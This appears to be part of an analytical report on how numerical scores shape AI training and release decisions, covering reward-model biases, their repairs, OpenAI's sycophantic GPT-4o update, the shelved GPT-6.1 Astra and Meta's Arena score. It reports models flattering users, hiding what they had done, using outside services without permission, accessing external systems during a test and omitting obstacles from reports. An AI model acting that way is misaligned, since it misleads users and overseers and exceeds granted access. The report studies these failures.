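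The source of the tilt seems to differ by feature. For list structure, people chose structured answers both in the training data and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, and the reward models' preferences mostly matched theirs. That tilt, if it is one, comes from the raters. The same is probably true of sycophancy, since the reward models scored sycophantic answers higher slightly less often than people chose them. For length, vagueness and jargon, the reward models' preferences differed from people's, so most of the excess seems to have arisen during training. Raters may still have contributed. When only one answer in a training pair had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, and training may have enlarged this small preference.

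The raters' share of the increase can't be expressed as a single percentage, because the effects of the steps multiply. In the list example above, optimization alone turned a 62% preference into a 96% rate. Without the preference, training would have left the rate at 30%. With the preference but a larger b, training would have raised the rate only a little.

None of the raters in these studies saw one criterion as a number and another in words, so the studies don't test whether quantification fixation passes from raters to a reward model. They do suggest that it might matter, because a tilt that applied to every rating would be at least as easy to learn as the length preference in WebGPT, where people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time.

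### Repairs and their side effects

Developers can intervene in the data, in the reward model or during training. The simplest approach is to remove the examples that introduce the bias. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists, which was 57% of the data. The bias almost disappeared, but the reward model became worse at judging difficult conversations.

Their alternative gives the reward model two outputs, called heads, whose sum must predict which answer won. Training penalizes the first head if its score rises or falls with the number of list items or bold words, and encourages the second head to follow those counts. The developer then discards the second head. This method worked about as well as deletion and avoided the loss of accuracy. Because it needs a count, it suits length and lists better than flattery.

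Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used artificial pairs of answers, some with the same content at different lengths and others with different content at the same length. They first tested the reward model on the same-content pairs. In 47% of nearly 50,000 comparisons where people had preferred the longer answer, changing only the length reversed the model's choice more often than not. They then retrained the model on the artificial pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used artificial pairs, adding a feature such as jargon to the losing answer so that the model would learn to disfavour that feature.

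| Repair | Effect on the bias | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing by length (Singhal and colleagues, Stack data) | Correlation with length: 0.55 to −0.09 | Accuracy fell from 70% to 62% |
| Deleting formatted answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Preference for lists: 92.5% to 52.5% | Accuracy on hard conversations fell from 71% to 64% |
| Two heads (Zhang and colleagues) | Preference for lists: 92.5% to 53.0% | No clear loss, but needs a countable feature |
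| Artificial pairs, five features (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Conflict with people: 39.4% to 32.5% | Conflict rose for structure and sycophancy |
| Artificial pairs, length (Kim and colleagues) | Accuracy when the shorter answer is better: 24.9% to 49.3% | Still no better than guessing |

The rows use different measures and different standards of success, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% preference for lists as unbiased, although people may have good reasons to prefer a list in a recipe. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the reward model with people, which is a better standard if the people can judge the feature. By that standard, most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, where conflict fell by 23 and 17 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for length.

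Kim and colleagues' reward model had been choosing the longer answer in three-quarters of the cases where people preferred the shorter one. After the repair it was right about half the time, so it had stopped favouring length but had not learned to recognize the better answer. A language model trained on the repaired reward wrote answers that were 45% shorter. Its win rate against another model rose from 19% to 37% in a comparison adjusted for length, and from 28% to 33% without the adjustment. Removing padding evidently helped, even though the reward model was otherwise weak.

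Most of these methods require the developer to know which feature to repair. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an exception, which tries to separate the causes of quality from everything else inside the reward model. Its rewards depended less on length than those from two methods designed for length. This would be valuable if it holds up, because developers often discover a bias only after users complain.

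Removing one bias can also create another. An earlier project, OffsetBias, repaired several biases in a reward model, but Zhang and colleagues found that the repaired model's preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a small language model with no length penalty subtracted from the reward, and then with penalties of two strengths. With the stronger penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions.

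The formula Sw/b predicts this kind of side effect. With unit variances, cutting the weight on length by a changes the average of any other feature by −ρa/b, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length. Hedged answers tend to be longer, so confidence and length are negatively correlated, and penalizing length makes the model's answers sound more confident. Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because a shorter answer leaves less room to work towards the right one. Even so, a fix aimed at length, a countable feature, seems to have made the answers less candid about uncertainty.

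The usual tests would not detect this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. The outcome depends on S, which describes what the language model tends to write, so the same repaired reward can help one language model and harm another. None of the 30 published works on repairs that they examined reported enough information to rule out substitution.

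They recommend training at least two different language models against the repaired reward, or using it to pick the best of several answers from each, and then checking what else changed. Developers should measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. The researchers acknowledge that this check covers only the features on the list. If training made a model less patient with frightened users and nobody had measured patience, the repair would still pass the check.

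## Scores against judgement in decisions to release or adopt a model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users. None of OpenAI's launch tests specifically measured flattery, though some staff who tried the model before release felt uneasy about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a detailed account of how it had weighed the model's good scores against the staff's unease.

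### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

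Before launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those on behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process did not yet include their work.

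OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

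OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. Indirect measurements or qualitative signals could be enough to block one, even when A/B tests looked good. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy.

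### Why the scores won

This looks like quantification fixation, with scores weighed against a feeling. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that researchers and engineers are deeply inclined to "trust the measurable over the gut check". He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to look at before the release, and thinks it is easy to assume that so many cover everything important.

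But Lambert also gives the simpler explanation that OpenAI had no measurement of what was wrong. If a sycophancy test had existed and the model had failed it, the people deciding would have had a bad score to weigh against the good ones. Both explanations could be true. The missing test explains why the scores looked good, and extra weight on numbers may explain why the testers' doubts didn't outweigh them. But the missing test alone is enough to explain the launch.

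OpenAI may also have deferred to its users more than to numbers. The A/B result came from users, while the doubts came from employees. A manager who thinks users are the best judges of what they want would have launched the update even if their praise had come as written comments instead of numbers.

A company could distinguish between these explanations by giving staff the files from past launches, without the outcomes, and asking whether they would release each model. Half the staff would see user reactions as percentages and testers' views as comments. The other half would see user reactions as a written summary and testers' views as scores. If the second group rejected more of the models that testers disliked, the format would be at least partly responsible.

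The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which its A/B tests also measured, among other things. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well on the test because it flattered users. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this, so the usual argument that numbers deserve extra weight because they are reliable doesn't apply. Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as users did in the A/B test.

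The episode is also limited as evidence, since we know about the testers' doubts only because the launch went badly. In its account, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its release, but didn't report how often testers doubted updates that turned out fine. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers doubt 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt 8 faulty ones and 27 good ones, so an update they doubted would have only a 23% chance of being faulty. Blocking every update they doubted would be worthwhile only if launching a faulty one did at least 3.4 times as much damage as delaying a good one. If testers doubted only 10% of good updates, the chance of a fault would rise to 47%, and launching a faulty update would need to do only slightly more damage than delaying a good one.

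A faulty update to a product with 500 million users could easily do more than 3.4 times as much damage as a delay. OpenAI's assessment of its own decision is therefore plausible even if its testers often raised false alarms. But OpenAI made that assessment days after the rollback, when vague warnings are likely to seem clearer than they did beforehand.

### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, leaves the final decision to the company's leaders, who accept or reject the safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends for models with dangerous capabilities. Some of OpenAI's thresholds are written descriptions, unlike Google DeepMind's score thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, from September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it now believed its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find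 and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Staff had run additional evaluations, but somebody still had to judge which systems were well protected and how many counted as "many". OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards.

A single incident can matter more than a score or an impression, because its seriousness can be clear without averaging over many trials. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

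The closest parallel to the GPT-4o decision came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) says the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But the model tried to hide what it had and hadn't done, and it used outside services without asking permission. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) says researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says the model scored poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI itself said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

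The model's honesty counted for more than its capabilities in the decision on GPT-6.1, but by then honesty was being measured too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, has sections on whether that model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for example when its search tool is broken. Staff therefore probably based the GPT-6.1 decision on test results, which they judged against a standard that the public reports don't specify.

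This supports the explanation that GPT-4o's main problem was a missing measurement. In 2025, OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress, but in 2026 such tests seem to have helped stop a release. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to act on qualitative signals when the metrics look good, because some important metrics looked bad.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is a closer test of that promise. Announcing the model, chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company had "more work ahead" to make its models "nice to work with". OpenAI had recognized a weakness in the model's personality, one of the criteria it had said could block a launch, and released it anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that feedback was mostly negative. In his view, the model solves extremely hard problems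 and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He bases this on reactions he gathered, not on a representative survey.

The test results for GPT-6.2 were mixed too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. No single score could settle whether this was acceptable. OpenAI can reasonably say it promised to consider personality, not to block every model users might find annoying. An awkward assistant is also less dangerous than one that encourages people to act on impulse.

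OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests the company used to assess risk thresholds from "additional informational assessments". This shows which results bear on a formal decision, but staff still have to interpret those results.

Developers have to rely more on judgement when their models become too capable for the tests to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model did so well on most automated tests of AI research ability that the scores could no longer rule out a level of autonomy that would call for stronger safeguards. The company relied mainly on a staff survey instead. None of the 16 respondents thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey produced a number, 0 of 16, but that number summarizes the impressions of people whose employer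 wanted to release the model.

| Decision | Test results | Other evidence | What it turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good | Testers felt it was slightly off | Numbers, or the users behind them |
| Opus 4.6 rated below a research threshold, February 2026 | Too high to be informative | 0 of 16 staff expected a replacement for a researcher | Judgement, reported as a count |
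| Pause in OpenAI's training, August 2026 | No score reported | A model accessed external systems | An incident |
| Astra rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, September 2026 | Further evaluations | A threshold defined in words | Judgement informed by tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Poor on alignment | Researchers' concerns | Probably test results |
| Launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Mixed on alignment | Known to need work on its manner | Judgement about mixed results |

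Staff unease alone did not stop a model with good scores in any of these cases. That doesn't show it never happens. A company that delays a model because testers dislike it has little reason to tell anyone, whereas a bad launch or a cancelled flagship makes the news.

OpenAI has meanwhile put more effort into measurement and documentation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, and says that stricter requirements are slowing releases. *How we measure alignment* (2026) begins by saying that the company "cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it". That is reasonable for claims about progress, but a tester can notice a serious fault before anyone knows how to measure it. The company uses fixed tests, monitors models in training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.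 Of these methods, auditing is most like the expert testing of GPT-4o, because its results depend on what the auditors think to try.

Changing how staff present the evidence might also help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. If the case for GPT-4o had included the claim "this model does not manipulate its users", somebody would have had to explain which test supported it. The testers' unease could then have counted as evidence against that claim, instead of being weighed against unrelated scores.

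### A score for a model nobody could download

Public rankings give developers another reason to favour scores, since customers and journalists will see them. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it second overall. Meta had earned this score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that developers could download. Its announcement mentioned the tuning, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

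Style control had lowered the experimental version only to fifth place, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap. Voters may also have liked its chatty, enthusiastic tone, which style control didn't adjust for. A buyer who relied on the score of 1,417 would have been misled even if they gave Arena scores the right weight, because the score belonged to another model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, which raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. If each version's score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17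 points, so an error of that size is realistic.

The part of a score that is due to luck fades as people vote on the published version. A gain from fitting the model to Arena's voters would last, and the researchers found that such gains could be large. They trained a model twice, once on data with no Arena conversations and once on a mixture with 70% Arena conversations. On a test built from similar questions, the first version had a win rate of 23.5% and the second 49.9%. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third between them.

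LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and argued that it isn't unfair for one developer to submit more models for testing than another. Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, led the research, so it also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, nobody disputes that Meta entered a model it didn't release. A developer can legitimately choose the version that voters like best, as long as it releases that version.

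Meta had good reason to want a high rank if it expected customers to notice one, whatever its own staff thought of the model, so quantification fixation isn't needed to explain any of this. Meta's behaviour is closer to what Nguyen calls value capture, although a company can pursue a score without coming to believe that the score is what matters.

### What adopters do with benchmark scores

It is less clear how much customers rely on rankings. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Interviewees generally treated scores as a sign of which model was better, but disagreed about whether scores were enough to base a decision on. Academics mostly thought public benchmarks were suitable for measuring research progress. People in product and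 policy roles often found benchmarks, even those their own organizations had designed, inadequate for important decisions because the goals were vague or the tasks were unlike real use.

These professionals don't sound overly impressed by numbers, but 19 interviews can't establish how common their attitude is. People can also be influenced by a number they describe as inadequate. In Chang and colleagues' restaurant experiments, the format shifted people's choices but hardly changed their stated priorities. To find out whether practitioners do the same, researchers would need to observe which models they adopt.

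Suppose a heating company is choosing between two models for customer advice. Model X answers 91% of 2,000 public benchmark questions correctly, and model Y answers 88%. Its engineers then try both models on 40 past customer cases and judge X's advice sound in 30 and Y's in 36. X leads by 3 percentage points on the benchmark, with a standard error of about 1. Y leads by 15 points in the trial, with a standard error of about 8 if the two sets of judgements are independent.

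The benchmark result is more certain, but the trial tests the work the company needs done. If a 3-point lead on general questions usually means a 1-point lead on heating advice, the trial is a much better guide. Counting the engineers' judgements also means that both pieces of evidence are numbers. A manager told only that the engineers "preferred Y" might have found it harder to weigh their view against the benchmark.

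An older experiment tested how a model's stated accuracy and people's own experience of the model affect their trust in it. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked members of the public to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own. Different groups read different figures for the model's accuracy on earlier data. A higher figure made people more likely to switch to the model's prediction and to say that they trusted it. But the accuracy they observed also affected their trust, and it changed how much the stated figure influenced them.

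The finding suggests that a benchmark score may matter most before an adopter has tried the model. It isn't evidence of quantification fixation, because stated and observed accuracy are measures of the same criterion, and no participant saw the stated accuracy described in words instead of as a number. Researchers can also show participants the outcomes of speed-dating predictions, whereas a company using a chatbot for legal or heating advice may not learn for months which answers were wrong.

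Experience can also lead people to give too little weight to a model's good average performance. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were less willing to bet on an algorithm's forecasts after watching it make mistakes, even if it had done better than a person. A buyer who sees a chatbot invent a court case during a demonstration may reject it despite a high benchmark score. Whether the buyer is wrong to reject it depends on how often rival products do the same, which one demonstration can't show.

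Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied how people weigh accuracy against interpretability, which is harder to measure. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. Participants wanted AI systems to be interpretable, meaning that people can understand how they reach their decisions, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when more interpretability meant less accuracy, participants prioritized accuracy, and did so most under those same conditions.

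The studies varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources, but did not test whether people gave accuracy more or less weight when it was expressed as a number. They therefore do not show that people favoured accuracy because it was quantified. A patient might sensibly prefer a correct diagnosis to an understandable one, however the accuracy is expressed. The effect of the stakes also suggests that people were responding to what accuracy would achieve for them.

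Interpretability can also be measured, for example by counting how many of 100 people correctly explain an AI system's decision after reading the system's explanation. If people preferred accuracy to interpretability by the same margin whichever of the two was given as a number, their preference would have little to do with numbers.
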